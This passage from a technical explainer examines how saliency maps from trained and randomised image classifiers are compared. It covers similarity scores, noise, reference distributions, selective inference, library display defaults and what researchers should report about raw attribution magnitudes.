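Replacing the network's weights with random ones reduced the mean saliency from 0.125 to 0.0000845, a factor of about 1,480, though a figure caption in the paper gives the factor as more than 2,400. The paper concludes that the scores come from learned weights and not from the structure of the images.

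The test does show that the trained network responds to these tissues, while this particular random network responds to almost nothing. Masking a tissue layer moves the trained network's logit by 0.125 on average, which is about three percentage points of probability for an undecided case.

But the study's main results are about which tissues matter most. In ordinary ultrasound images, a membrane deep in the connective tissue scored 0.420, muscle 0.279 and deep fat 0.209. A fall in the mean gives no information about this order. A random network that ranked the tissues in the same way would still pass a test based on the mean, like untrained model A in the four-pixel example.

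The random network might well produce a similar ranking, because masking a large layer removes more of the scan whatever the weights are. The researchers suspect that muscle scored highly in these images mainly because of its volume. Muscle ranked last after they divided each layer's score by its volume.

The expected fall in magnitude can also occur without any difference in learning. Dividing the last layer of the trained network by 1,480 would reduce every score by that factor, but the network would still make the same predictions from the same features.

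The size of the fall is also hard to interpret for other reasons. The researchers don't state how they drew the random weights. The network also has an unusual first stage, which computes a weight for every point in the scan and multiplies the scan by these weights before the classifier receives it. If a randomised first stage gives weights near zero, the classifier gets an almost blank scan whether or not a tissue layer is masked. The scores could then fall sharply because of the first stage alone, whatever the classifier's own weights are.

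Another test in the same study gives better evidence for the ranking. The researchers added tissue layers to an empty scan, or removed them from a full one, in order of their scores. The logit responded more strongly to this order than to those given by Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. However, the test favours the method because the method is itself based on masking.

### Gradients before and after training

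Few published studies directly compare the size of saliency maps from trained and untrained networks. The available comparisons are *LAYER*, the sums that Sundararajan and Taly printed under a handful of digit images, and a few scattered examples. Such comparisons take little compute, because a gradient map needs only one backward pass per image.

The closest systematic measurements come from research on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a small change in its input. For a network, this equals the largest gradient norm at any input, with the gradients of all outputs taken together. Khromov and Singh could not search every possible input, so they took the largest norm over the training examples. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals modelled on MNIST, and averaged over four runs. From initialisation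 to the end of training, this largest norm grew 63-fold in a network with 256 units per hidden layer and 40-fold in one with 65,536. They report the same upward trend for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet.

These results support the expectation that training increases gradients. But they describe the steepest training example, not a typical one, and they cover all classes together, whereas a saliency map usually explains one. The factors are also far below the 1,480 in *LAYER*, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues' randomised Inception network showed the opposite effect. There is no standard gap to compare a new measurement with.

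Theory does not supply one either. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that researchers still do not fully understand how the Lipschitz constant changes during training, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) calls this an open problem.

Two networks can also differ in magnitude because of how they were trained. Dherin and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large weights, routinely used to prevent overfitting, lowered the trained network's geometric complexity. The training algorithm may also matter. According to *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023), networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent had a smaller upper bound on the Lipschitz constant than those trained with either of two adaptive methods, on every dataset and architecture tested.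 This evidence is weaker because upper bounds can be extremely loose. In Khromov and Singh's ResNet-50, the upper bound exceeded the largest measured norm by about 40 orders of magnitude.

Larger gradients can accompany worse performance. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. As width increased, the gradient norm and the error on new images both rose until the networks were just large enough to fit the training images, then fell. Judging learning by gradient size would therefore have favoured networks near the peak over wider ones that performed better.

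Networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise, are the hardest case. The measurements conflict:

- *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) compared VGG networks that had fitted true or random labels perfectly. Four measures based on the size of the weights were always higher for random labels.
- Dherin and colleagues found that the gradients of a ResNet-18 shrank as they made more of the labels wrong.
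- Khromov and Singh shuffled between none and all of the labels of CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. As the share rose, the gradient norm first grew and then fell.

Khromov and Singh's explanation could reconcile these results. To memorise arbitrary labels, a network may have to give very different outputs for similar images, which requires steep gradients. If there is too much noise to memorise, the network does best by giving nearly the same output for every image. For example, if the labels are randomly +1 or −1 with equal probability and the network can't memorise them, its best prediction is 0 for every image, so its gradient is also 0.

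However, a network can memorise its data without steep gradients. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) describes a network whose design limits how fast its output can change with the input, but which still reached high accuracy on CIFAR-100 training images with random labels. A network that has only memorised its data can therefore have larger or smaller gradients than one that learned the true classes, so magnitude alone is not enough to tell them apart.

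## Whether similarity scores can detect learned structure

If magnitude alone can't show that a network has learned something, the evidence has to come from the pattern of its saliency map. Researchers usually score how similar a trained network's map is to an untrained network's, and read a low score as a sign that training shaped the map. But a low score isn't enough to show this, because it can have at least two other causes. A difference in scale can lower some similarity scores, and noise can lower nearly all of them.

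### What rescaling does to each score

As the four-pixel example showed, Pearson, Spearman and cosine scores ignore a positive constant factor $a$. Pearson correlation also ignores any constant $b$ added to every pixel:

$$r(au + b,\, v) = r(u, v)$$

Adding such a constant does change cosine similarity. Spearman correlation discards more information than cosine similarity or Pearson correlation, because it stays the same under any change that keeps the pixels in the same order of brightness. Cubing the trained map from the four-pixel example turns 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 into 0.512, 0.064, 0.008 and 0. This raises the brightest pixel's share of the total from 57% to 88%, yet the Spearman correlation between the two versions is still 1, while the Pearson correlation is 0.92.

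Pearson and Spearman tests give exactly the same result on raw attributions as on min-max scaled maps, so a researcher can't use them to recover the magnitude.

SSIM has the opposite fault. For a map and a copy of it divided by $k$, leaving out the two constants, both factors of the formula equal $2k/(k^2+1)$, so

$$\text{SSIM} = \left(\frac{2k}{k^2+1}\right)^2$$

| Copy divided by | Pearson, Spearman and cosine | SSIM without constants |
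|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.000004 |

On raw attributions, SSIM can be near 0 for two identical patterns, and its constants don't fix this. When both maps are faint, the constants can cause the opposite error and bring the score of two unrelated patterns close to 1. For example, if two unrelated maps both have a mean and standard deviation of 0.001, the usual constants for a range of 0 to 1 give an SSIM of about 0.998. This happens because the constants are much larger than the maps' squared means and variances.

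Rescaling the maps before comparing them avoids this problem, but the score then depends on the choice of scale. Binder and colleagues explain that the maximum is a poor choice because the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution grows with $n$, from about 3.2 for 1,000 draws to about 4.4 for 100,000, and varies a lot from sample to sample. If one pixel rises to twice the old maximum and the rest of the map stays the same, dividing by the maximum halves every other pixel's normalised value, and SSIM between the old and new maps falls to about 0.64 in patches that don't contain that pixel.

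The mean squared difference between raw maps keeps the magnitude, but at the cost of the pattern. Write $a$ and $b$ for the root second moments of the two maps. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2 = (a - b)^2 + 2ab\,\big(1 - \cos(u, v)\big)$$

The first term measures the difference in size, and the second measures the difference in pattern. If $b$ is a thousand times smaller than $a$, the second term almost vanishes. In the four-pixel example, the trained map's mean squared difference is 0.2096 from untrained A, which has the same pattern, and 0.2099 from untrained B, which has the reverse pattern. Reporting size and pattern as separate numbers is better than relying on one score for both.

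### Why noise gets an excellent score

A saliency method that ignored the network and returned new random numbers each time would produce unrelated maps for the trained and randomised networks, so it would appear perfectly sensitive to randomisation. Binder and colleagues prove that no method can do better if the covariance between the two maps is not negative. This condition is plausible when both maps take some structure from the same image.

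Their proof for SSIM is short. With the means and variances of two patches fixed, the score depends on the maps only through the covariance $\sigma_{uv}$ in the numerator of the second factor. The smallest value that the condition allows is $\sigma_{uv} = 0$, which is what independent noise gives. What remains is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2 + C_2}$$

For patches with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the usual $C_2$ of 0.0009, this is about 0.011. The same argument applies to Spearman correlation, with ranks in place of values, and the minimum is exactly 0.

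Replacing the similarity score with a distance doesn't help. For the mean squared difference after division by the root second moment, the largest possible value under the same condition is

$$2 - 2\,\frac{\mu_u \mu_v}{\sqrt{E[u^2]}\sqrt{E[v^2]}}$$

Noise also reaches this maximum, which is 2 when the maps have means near zero. Binder and colleagues found it suspicious that the plain gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2 in their experiments. The value alone can't show whether the maps are noise, because a map that had changed completely for good reasons would also score 2.

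The condition excludes some real cases. Untrained B has a negative covariance with the trained map, and its normalised squared difference is 1.62, well above the 0.83 that unrelated noise with the same mean and spread would get. Anti-correlated maps also occur in practice. But noise scores near zero on any correlation measure, and most researchers would count that as a clear pass.

Gradients in deep ReLU networks can behave like random numbers. They may change abruptly between two nearly identical images, an effect known as gradient shattering. Running a gradient-based saliency method twice on the same image won't reveal this, because the gradient at a fixed image doesn't change between runs.

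A simple model shows how much noise could matter. Suppose each map is a stable pattern plus independent noise, and noise makes up a share $\nu$ of the variance in both. If the stable patterns have a Pearson correlation of $\rho$, the measured correlation is

$$r = (1 - \nu)\,\rho$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, a noise-free method scores 0.8 after randomisation, a method with 50% noise scores 0.4, and one with 75% noise scores 0.2. All three depend equally on the weights, but a ranking that favours low similarity would put the noisiest first.

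A low correlation with an untrained network's map does not prove that a saliency map reflects learned structure, because randomly generated maps would also have a low correlation. This weakens the yes-or-no version of the test, the rankings and comparisons between networks. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* concludes that pretraining makes explanations depend more on learned weights. Its randomisation test counts a low absolute correlation as dependence, so noisier maps from the pretrained networks would also make their explanations appear more dependent.

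A high correlation is also ambiguous, because it can come from pixels that are zero in both maps or from trained lower layers that the experimenter has not yet randomised.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

Hedström and colleagues propose two repairs. The first, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), applies the idea behind SmoothGrad to the test itself. It adds random noise to the image $N$ times, computes a map for each noisy copy, and compares the averages:

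$$q = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{e}_i\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the original network's map for the $i$-th noisy copy, $\hat{e}_i$ is the randomised network's map for the same copy, and $\rho$ is a similarity score (SSIM in their experiments). They tried 1, 20, 50 and 300 copies, and recommend 50 because the results changed steeply up to that number and little after it.

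If the noise in the maps is independent from copy to copy, averaging 50 of them divides its variance by 50. In the simple model with $\rho = 0.8$, that gives:

| Noise share of each map | Correlation, one map | Correlation, average of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Averaging nearly removes the advantage of moderately noisy methods, but not that of pure noise, because the average of 50 random maps is another random map. A random number generator would still rank first if the score were a correlation.

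Averaging had the predicted effect on 1,000 ImageNet images, with layers randomised from the bottom up. It strongly raised the SSIM scores of gradient-based methods, so their maps looked less sensitive to the weights, but it barely changed the scores of Guided Backpropagation and the positive-only version of LRP. The largest gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

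That is only about a tenth of the gap. Either noise explains a small part of the difference between methods, or this kind of averaging doesn't remove most of the noise. The experiment is better evidence that the effect runs in the direction Binder and colleagues argue than that it is important.

The averaged maps also differ from the maps a user would see. Smooth MPRT applied to the plain gradient is essentially the ordinary test applied to SmoothGrad, so it provides little evidence about the gradient on its own. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noise may be a property of the method itself and that removing it first could give unrepresentative results. The smoothed test also takes much more computation. Testing VGG-16 layer by layer requires 850 maps per image, compared with 17 in the ordinary test, which uses one for the trained network and one after each of 16 layers is randomised.

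### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

The second repair, Efficient MPRT, needs only two maps and doesn't compare them pixel by pixel. Hedström and colleagues reason that a fully random network has less to explain, so its map should be more disordered than the trained network's. They measure disorder by sorting a map's attributions into $B$ bins, usually 100, and computing the entropy of the resulting histogram:

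$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The entropy is 0 if every pixel falls into one bin and $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ if the pixels fill all 100 bins equally. The test result is the relative rise after full randomisation:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, for example, $q$ is 0.5. Random attributions are as disordered before randomisation as after it, so their $q$ is about 0. In principle, this stops pure noise from scoring well. In the experiments, random attributions consistently ranked lower than in the original test, though not always last, as LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below them in some settings.

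The histogram discards scale, just as the correlations do. If the bins run from a map's smallest value to its largest, dividing the map by 1,000 shrinks the bins and the values equally, so every pixel stays in its bin. Hedström and colleagues count this "implicit normalisation" as an advantage because the experimenter doesn't have to choose how to normalise. But it also means the test, like the scores it replaces, gives no information about raw magnitude.

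The histogram also discards position, which is more serious. Moving the pixels around doesn't change how many fall into each bin. In the four-pixel example, the maps from untrained A and untrained B have the same entropy as the trained network's map, so $q$ is 0 for each, even though B reverses the map. If randomisation moved a bright spot from a bird to the sky behind it without changing the spread of values, the test would not detect the change.

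Outliers can distort the result in either direction. For example, 10,000 pixels with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have an entropy of about 4.6. Adding one pixel with the value 100 makes the bins so wide that all the other pixels fall into the first one, and the entropy drops to about 0.001. Gradient maps often have a few extreme values, so experimenters should check how much the result depends on them.

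A map that goes completely blank after randomisation is also a problem for $q$. Its entropy is 0, so $q$ is −1, the lowest possible result, even though losing the weights had an obvious effect on the map.

Hedström and colleagues disturbed the images and the network weights to see whether the new tests are more reliable than the original. A reliable test's scores and rankings should change when the disturbance is large but not when it is small. They combined the outcomes into a reliability score from 0 to 1 for four combinations of dataset and network, each with four groups of saliency methods. Of the three tests, Efficient MPRT was the most reliable in nine of the 16 cases and Smooth MPRT in the other seven.

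The margins are small, however. Averaged over all 16 cases, the scores are 0.65 for Efficient MPRT, 0.62 for Smooth MPRT and 0.61 for the original, and many of the individual differences are within the reported variation. A reliable test is also not necessarily valid, because it can give stable scores while measuring something other than learned structure, such as the shape of a histogram.

### Scores that disagree about the same maps

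Experiments from 2026 show how much the choice of score can matter. *qZACH-ViT* presents a small image classifier that computes evidence for each of 196 patches and compares its built-in map with several other methods. The table below gives the average scores over 28 medical images after full randomisation. The last column is the share of the top 10% of patches that the two maps had in common, which would be about 0.10 by chance.

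| Method | Cosine similarity | Spearman correlation | Overlap of top patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. For both RISE and the built-in map, the maps from before and after randomisation had high cosine similarity, but their top patches overlapped no more than expected by chance.

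The paper blames the cosine score, which it considers unreliable for smooth maps without negative values. A short calculation supports this. For two uncorrelated maps with the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

The cosine similarity is 0.96 if the values vary by 20% around their mean and 0.999 if they vary by 3%, because the score mostly measures the constant background that both maps share.

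*qZACH-ViT* normalises the evidence in its built-in map with a softmax, which, unlike min-max scaling, doesn't cancel a constant factor. Two patches with evidence of 2 and 0 get shares of 0.88 and 0.12, but if the evidence is first divided by 1,000, they get 0.5005 and 0.4995. An untrained network with tiny evidence would therefore have an almost flat map, which would have a high cosine similarity to any other fairly even map. So a loss of raw magnitude could make the maps look more alike, but the paper doesn't report the raw evidence needed to check whether it did.

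The scores also disagree about integrated gradients. Its overlap of 0.225 is more than twice the chance level and the second highest of the six methods in the full comparison. This doesn't fit the description in *qZACH-ViT* of integrated gradients as the method most clearly sensitive to the weights on all the paper's measures.

*Playing the Network Backward* found a different split with LIME and KernelSHAP. Both methods divide the image into superpixels, patches of similar colour, then hide some of them at a time and estimate how much each one contributes to the output. Two scores, averaged over 565 ImageNet images, compare the maps before and after full randomisation. One is the Spearman correlation of absolute values, and the other is the edge-based correlation between histograms of gradients (HOG):

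| Network and method | Spearman | HOG |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, LIME | 0.257 | 0.864 |
| VGG-16, KernelSHAP | 0.075 | 0.868 |
| ViT-B/16, LIME | 0.248 | 0.861 |
| ViT-B/16, KernelSHAP | 0.131 | 0.867 |

Because the superpixels come from the image, the edges in the map lie in the same places for every network. The network determines only the value inside each superpixel. The method therefore produces a high HOG correlation regardless of the network, so the low Spearman correlation better indicates whether the values changed.

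HOG and Spearman scores can also rank two networks in opposite orders for the same method. For one version of LRP, the Spearman correlation was 0.092 on VGG-16 and 0.254 on ResNet-50, which suggests that the method is more sensitive on VGG-16. The HOG correlations were 0.370 and 0.130, respectively, which suggests the reverse.

On ResNet-50, LIME and KernelSHAP score 0 in both columns of the paper's results only because the paper assigns that score to constant maps. The maps were constant because the randomised network's output no longer depended on the superpixels. A constant map has zero standard deviation, so its correlation is undefined. The assigned 0 is the ideal score, whereas Efficient MPRT would give the same maps −1, the worst.

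A strongly negative score also shows that the trained and untrained networks' maps are related. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had a Spearman correlation of −0.502 on ResNet-50, so high values in one map tended to match low values in the other. Treating lower scores as better would rank this result above noise, so *Playing the Network Backward* treats values closest to zero as the best sign of change.

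No single score suits all of these maps. Spearman correlation and top-patch overlap help show whether the important regions moved, and HOG similarity helps show whether the outlines moved. Cosine similarity is informative for signed maps with a mean near zero but misleading for smooth positive maps. Any score means little without a baseline for what it would be if training had no effect on the maps.

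### Finding the value to expect without learning

Zero correlation and maximum distance are often the wrong reference values for unrelated networks. Two untrained networks produce correlated maps if both maps copy the image. *Playing the Network Backward* compares backward paths and found a distance of about 0.94 to 0.97 between unrelated random networks for the gradient-based version, below the maximum of 1. Many paths end early at units that are inactive in both networks, and these count as shared. Against a reference value of 1, a randomised network would have appeared to keep some of what it had learned.

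Localisation scores illustrate the same point. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* measures how many of a map's top-ranked pixels lie inside a region that experts marked, taking as many pixels as the region contains. A random ranking would score the region's share of the image. For integrated gradients on ResNet-18, the comparison looks like this:

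| Images | Score | Share of image marked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 0.228 | 0.181 | 1.3 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.347 | 0.297 | 1.2 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 0.029 | 0.014 | 2.1 |

The scores for collapsed lungs are near zero, as the paper says, but relative to chance they are the best of the three. A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that the network learned where to look, because the marked regions tend to lie away from the borders of the image, and an untrained network might favour those areas too.

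Arun and colleagues (2020) tested saliency methods on chest X-rays, using the similarity of 50 random pairs of maps as a threshold. To pass, a method's similarity score had to fall below that threshold after randomisation. This is a clear improvement on judging by eye, but its strictness depends on what the paired maps have in common. Maps for two patients share the general layout of a chest, which makes the threshold higher and easier to pass than it would be with maps for unrelated photographs.

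For detecting learned structure, the most relevant pairs are maps of the same image from different untrained networks. They share the image, the architecture and the saliency method, and lack only training. Their scores form a reference distribution, the range to expect when no learned structure is present. An experimenter can build one as follows:

1. Create many untrained networks with the same architecture and initialisation scheme but different random seeds.
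2. Compute maps from all of them and from the trained network, using the same images and the same processing.
3. For each network, the trained one included, average its similarity to all the others over all the images.
4. Check where the trained network's average ranks.

If training made no difference to the maps, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in this ranking. With $R$ untrained networks, of which $k$ have an average as low as the trained network's or lower, the probability of so extreme a rank is

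$$p = \frac{k + 1}{R + 1}$$

With five seeds, the p-value can't fall below 1/6, or about 0.17. It takes 19 seeds to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01. Adding images makes the averages steadier but doesn't lower these limits, because the same few networks produce all the maps. The weather forecasting study by Lucatelli and colleagues is convincing because its result was so consistent, but it used five random networks, so this test could not have confirmed the result at the usual 0.05 level.

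A reference distribution also prevents noise from being counted as learned structure. If a random number generator produces the maps, they all have a similarity of 0 to one another, so the trained network's maps don't stand out from the untrained networks'. The plain gradient is a harder case because, in the theorem by Nie and colleagues, random networks have gradients that look like noise. Their maps may therefore be as unlike one another as they are unlike the trained network's. The test would then find no difference even if the trained network's gradient had a meaningful pattern.

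Comparing several trained networks with one another fills this gap. If networks trained from different seeds have similar maps, and untrained ones don't, noise can't be the reason. Made-up correlations show how to read the combinations:

| What the maps contain | Trained with untrained | Untrained with each other | Trained with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the image | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
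| Noise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned structure on top of image structure | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Learned structure, with noise before training | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first column alone would rank pure noise equal to the last row and above the third. Distinguishing them requires comparing that column with the other two. The drawbacks are that this requires training extra networks, and that their agreement would not reveal a feature only one of them learned.

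### Testing one salient region

A reference distribution describes a method and a network over a set of images. But sometimes an analyst wants to know about one bright region in one map, such as whether a highlighted spot on a scan differs from the surrounding tissue or is just random variation in the pixels.

An ordinary significance test gives the wrong answer here because the network selects the region using the same pixels that the test uses. Suppose an image consists of 100 pixels of standard normal noise and a map highlights the brightest one. In a standard one-sided test at the 5% level, a pixel is significant if its value exceeds 1.645. The brightest of the 100 pixels exceeds that threshold 99.4% of the time.

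Min-max normalisation gives every map that isn't constant a pixel with the value 1. Any threshold below 1 will therefore mark a salient region, even in an untrained network's map where the raw attributions are tiny.

Selective inference is a branch of statistics that corrects for this kind of choice. It compares the observed result only with results that would have led to the same selection. In the example, let the brightest pixel have the value 2.5 and the next brightest 2.3. The first pixel would have been selected only if its value was above 2.3, so the corrected probability is

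$$p = \frac{P(Z \ge 2.5)}{P(Z \ge 2.3)} = \frac{0.0062}{0.0107} \approx 0.58$$

The uncorrected value is 0.0062. What looked like strong evidence is an ordinary result for the brightest of many pixels.

The same logic applies to a saliency map but needs more computation. The analyst picks a measure, such as average brightness inside the region minus average brightness outside it, and assumes that the image is a true signal plus normal noise of known size. The software then varies this measure while holding the rest of the image fixed, and finds every value at which the network would still mark the same region. The probability comes from a normal distribution restricted to those values. This is feasible for ReLU networks because they are linear within each pattern of active units, so for suitable saliency methods the software can find where the marked region changes by solving linear inequalities.

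A small probability means that the region differs from its surroundings in the image, not that training caused the network to highlight it. An untrained network that responds to edges could highlight a tumour and produce an equally small probability, so the analyst still has to compare the region with those that untrained networks select in the same scan.

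## How to report raw magnitudes beside a displayed map

The comparisons described so far all start from raw attributions, but readers of a paper usually see only the coloured map. Binder and colleagues call scaling for display and scaling for comparison "non-equivalent goals", and accept dividing by the maximum only for display.

One pixel determines the maximum, so a single outlier can shrink every other value in the normalised map. If 9,999 pixels in a map of 10,000 have an attribution of 1 and the other has 100, dividing by the maximum leaves the ordinary pixels at 0.01. The root mean square takes in every pixel and is only 1.41, so dividing by it leaves them at 0.71.

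Less extreme maps have the same problem. For $n$ independent values with density $f$, the usual large-sample formula for the variance of an estimated quantile $q_p$ is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{q}_p) \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{n\,f(q_p)^2}$$

Far in the tail, $f$ is tiny and the variance is large. In a 224-by-224 map of independent normal noise, the maximum varies by about 7% from one map to the next, the 99th percentile by 0.7% and the root second moment by 0.3%. Real attributions often have heavier tails than normal noise, which makes the maximum even less stable.

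Dividing a map by its root second moment, which Binder and colleagues prefer for comparisons, removes overall magnitude as completely as dividing by the maximum does. In the four-pixel example, the divisor is 0.458 for the trained map and 0.000458 for untrained A, and both maps become 1.75, 0.87, 0.44 and 0. Only the divisor retains the magnitude, so researchers should report it with the map.

### Display options and their costs

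The table applies five ways of drawing a map to the trained model and untrained A. Brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Display | Brightest pixel, trained | Brightest pixel, untrained A | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image scale with a colour bar in raw units | 1 | 1 | Misleads anyone who ignores the numbers |
| Shared scale | 1 | 0.001 | The fainter map's pattern disappears |
| Shared logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.23 | Less contrast within each map |
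| Per-image scale, clipped at a percentile | 1 | 1 | The strongest pixels look equal, and magnitude stays hidden |
| Per-image scale with a raw total printed below | 1 | 1 | The number is easy to overlook, and a signed sum can cancel |

Plotting the maps on a shared scale is the most direct way to show their magnitudes, as long as they come from the same method and explain the same type of output.

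*Visual-TCAV* (2024) tested how scaling each map separately affects maps that show where a concept appears in an image. The method takes its scaling bounds from a set of example images and applies them to every map. In a test with artificial tags, one version of these shared bounds gave an activation of 0.0001 on negative images for the first tag and 0.0003 for the second. Per-image min-max scaling raised these figures to 0.4406 and 0.2668, so the maps highlighted a tag that was absent. Per-image scaling had slightly lower squared error for both tags, though. The experiment didn't involve untrained networks, but the same mechanism applies to them.

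A shared scale reduces contrast. A user started *Improve contrast of interaction heatmaps*, a GitHub discussion about the InterpretML library, because they found the contrast too low. A maintainer explains there that early releases scaled each plot independently, but the developers switched to one range for all plots after noticing how users read them. InterpretML's plots show interactions between features rather than pixels, but the trade-off is the same.

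Clipping can be combined with a shared scale. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) pools the attributions from a set of maps, picks a lower and an upper percentile, and rescales the values between them to run from 0 to 1. The result depends on which maps are in the pool. For example, a pool might contain one map from a trained network and 19 much fainter maps of the same size from untrained networks. The trained map supplies 5% of the values, so clipping at the pool's 99th percentile makes the top 20% of that map uniformly bright. Computing the upper limit from the trained maps alone avoids this.

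A logarithmic scale keeps both maps visible, but it can make large differences within a map look small. The trained model's first and third pixels, 0.8 and 0.2, differ by a factor of four but appear at 0.98 and 0.83. Zero has no logarithm, so the plotting code has to assign it a colour, and signed maps need separate treatment for positive and negative values. The scale suits a figure about magnitude better than one about location.

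Two rows of maps work better than one for comparing a trained and an untrained model. The first row gives each map its own scale, with a colour bar in raw units, so that readers can compare the patterns. The second row uses a shared scale, so that readers can see the difference in magnitude without reading numbers.

### What plotting libraries do by default

Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, takes absolute values by default, scales each map separately and draws no colour bar. Switching on the colour bar doesn't reveal the raw magnitudes, because it shows the normalised values, from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. The plotting function also has no setting for using the same range across maps.

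By default, Captum clips by share of total attribution rather than by percentile of pixels. It finds the strongest pixels that together hold 2% of the total and divides by the smallest of them. This works for the map with a single pixel at 100, which holds about 1% of the total. If that pixel were 1,000, it would hold 9% and set the scale by itself, leaving every other pixel at 0.001, whereas the 99th percentile would still be 1. Captum's rule therefore fails when a single pixel is very extreme, which is when clipping matters most.

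Captum warns that a picture may be misleading, but only if the divisor is below 0.00001. For untrained A the divisor is 0.0008, so its map gets no warning even though it is a thousand times fainter than the trained one. In a 2020 exchange with the GitHub user andreimargeloiu, a contributor explained that Captum at the time left near-zero maps unnormalised because normalising them could magnify noise or rounding errors and mislead people. Release notes on Safety CLI list a later change that made the code normalise these maps too.

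Other libraries make similar choices:

- Seldon's Alibi has a plotting function with the same defaults as Captum's.
- pytorch-grad-cam, in a copy on Hugging Face, subtracts each map's minimum and divides by the new maximum plus 0.0000001. The small constant prevents division by zero, and it dims a map noticeably only if the map's range is about that small.
- MONAI, a library for medical imaging, maps each map's minimum to 1 and its maximum to 0, so the strongest pixel gets the lowest number.
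- Zennit's *Visualizing Results* describes min-max scaling as the default but lets users fix the range themselves. It also warns that the default shifts the zero of signed maps, which can then look mostly negative on a blue-white-red scale.

SHAP, a library for Shapley-value attributions, has the best default of this group. According to a copy of its code on Snyk, the image plot uses one symmetric range for all the maps in a call, set at the 99.9th percentile of their absolute values, and labels the colour bar in raw units. The function has no argument for the range, so separate calls for a trained and an untrained model produce separate scales, though a careful reader can still see the difference by comparing the colour bars.

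### What researchers report

Incomplete reporting dates back to the method's introduction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that Simonyan and colleagues did not disclose how they normalised their maps in 2013. *Unifying VXAI* reviewed 362 publications and reports that there is still no agreed protocol for evaluating explanations.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item reporting checklist, dated July 2026. Under the items that apply directly to displayed maps, researchers should state which output they explain, which baseline they use, and whether they took absolute values, normalised, clipped or smoothed the map before showing it. They should also report random seeds if the computation involves sampling, and the result of at least one randomisation test.

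None of the ten checklist items covers a map's raw minimum, maximum, sum or norm, so a study could follow them all and still leave readers unable to tell a map that accounts for 1.4 logits from one that accounts for 0.0014.

Even the checklist's own example is incomplete. It specifies the logit, a blurred baseline, 200 integration steps and an integration error below 1% for integrated gradients on a ResNet-50. But the display item contains only "pixel-level attribution", with nothing about signs or scaling. The randomisation test is recorded as a pass, without a score. The other example, about credit risk, does include a score, with a cosine similarity below 0.1.

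In their otherwise careful paper on GNN-VIEW, the weather-forecasting tool from October 2026, Lucatelli and colleagues give no raw magnitudes for the trained or the randomised networks. They do state their baseline (the average climate), their integration steps and their five random seeds, and they rank the input fields by their share of the total absolute attribution. They scale each panel to its own largest absolute attribution, leaving out the forecast location. The model copies that location's previous value straight to its output, so the location would probably dominate the scale.

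They describe the saliency map for past rainfall in a rainfall forecast as weak, and show it beside a map for temperature. Each panel has its own colour scale, so the colours can't show that one map is weaker than the other. The ranking gives better support, since past rainfall is not among the ten inputs with the largest shares. But a share is relative to one forecast's total, so it doesn't show whether that total was large or small.

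*LAYER*, the back-pain study, did the reverse, giving raw means but not the initialisation behind its random weights.

### A minimum report

A report that covers both magnitude and pattern fits into a caption and a small table. It should contain:

- **The output:** the class, whether the map explains a logit or a probability, the value of that output for the image and for the baseline, and the model's test accuracy.
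- **The baseline:** the exact reference input, if the method uses one.
- **The signs:** how the code merged the colour channels, whether it took absolute values, and in which order.
- **The scaling rule:** the divisor, any clipping, and which maps share the scale.
- **The raw numbers:** the minimum, maximum, sum, sum of absolute values and norm, all computed before clipping or taking absolute values of the merged map.
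- **The untrained comparison:** the initialisation scheme and its scale, the treatment of stored batch-normalisation statistics, and the number of seeds.

A caption that mentions only "absolute values" could describe any of several different maps, because the result depends on how the colour channels are merged. Captum adds the channels and then takes the absolute value, whereas *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) takes the absolute values first and then adds them. If a pixel's three attributions are 0.5, −0.5 and 0, Captum's order gives 0 and the other order gives 1. Tětková and colleagues compare further ways of merging channels. For this pixel, the mean is 0, the largest absolute value is 0.5 and the root mean square is 0.41.

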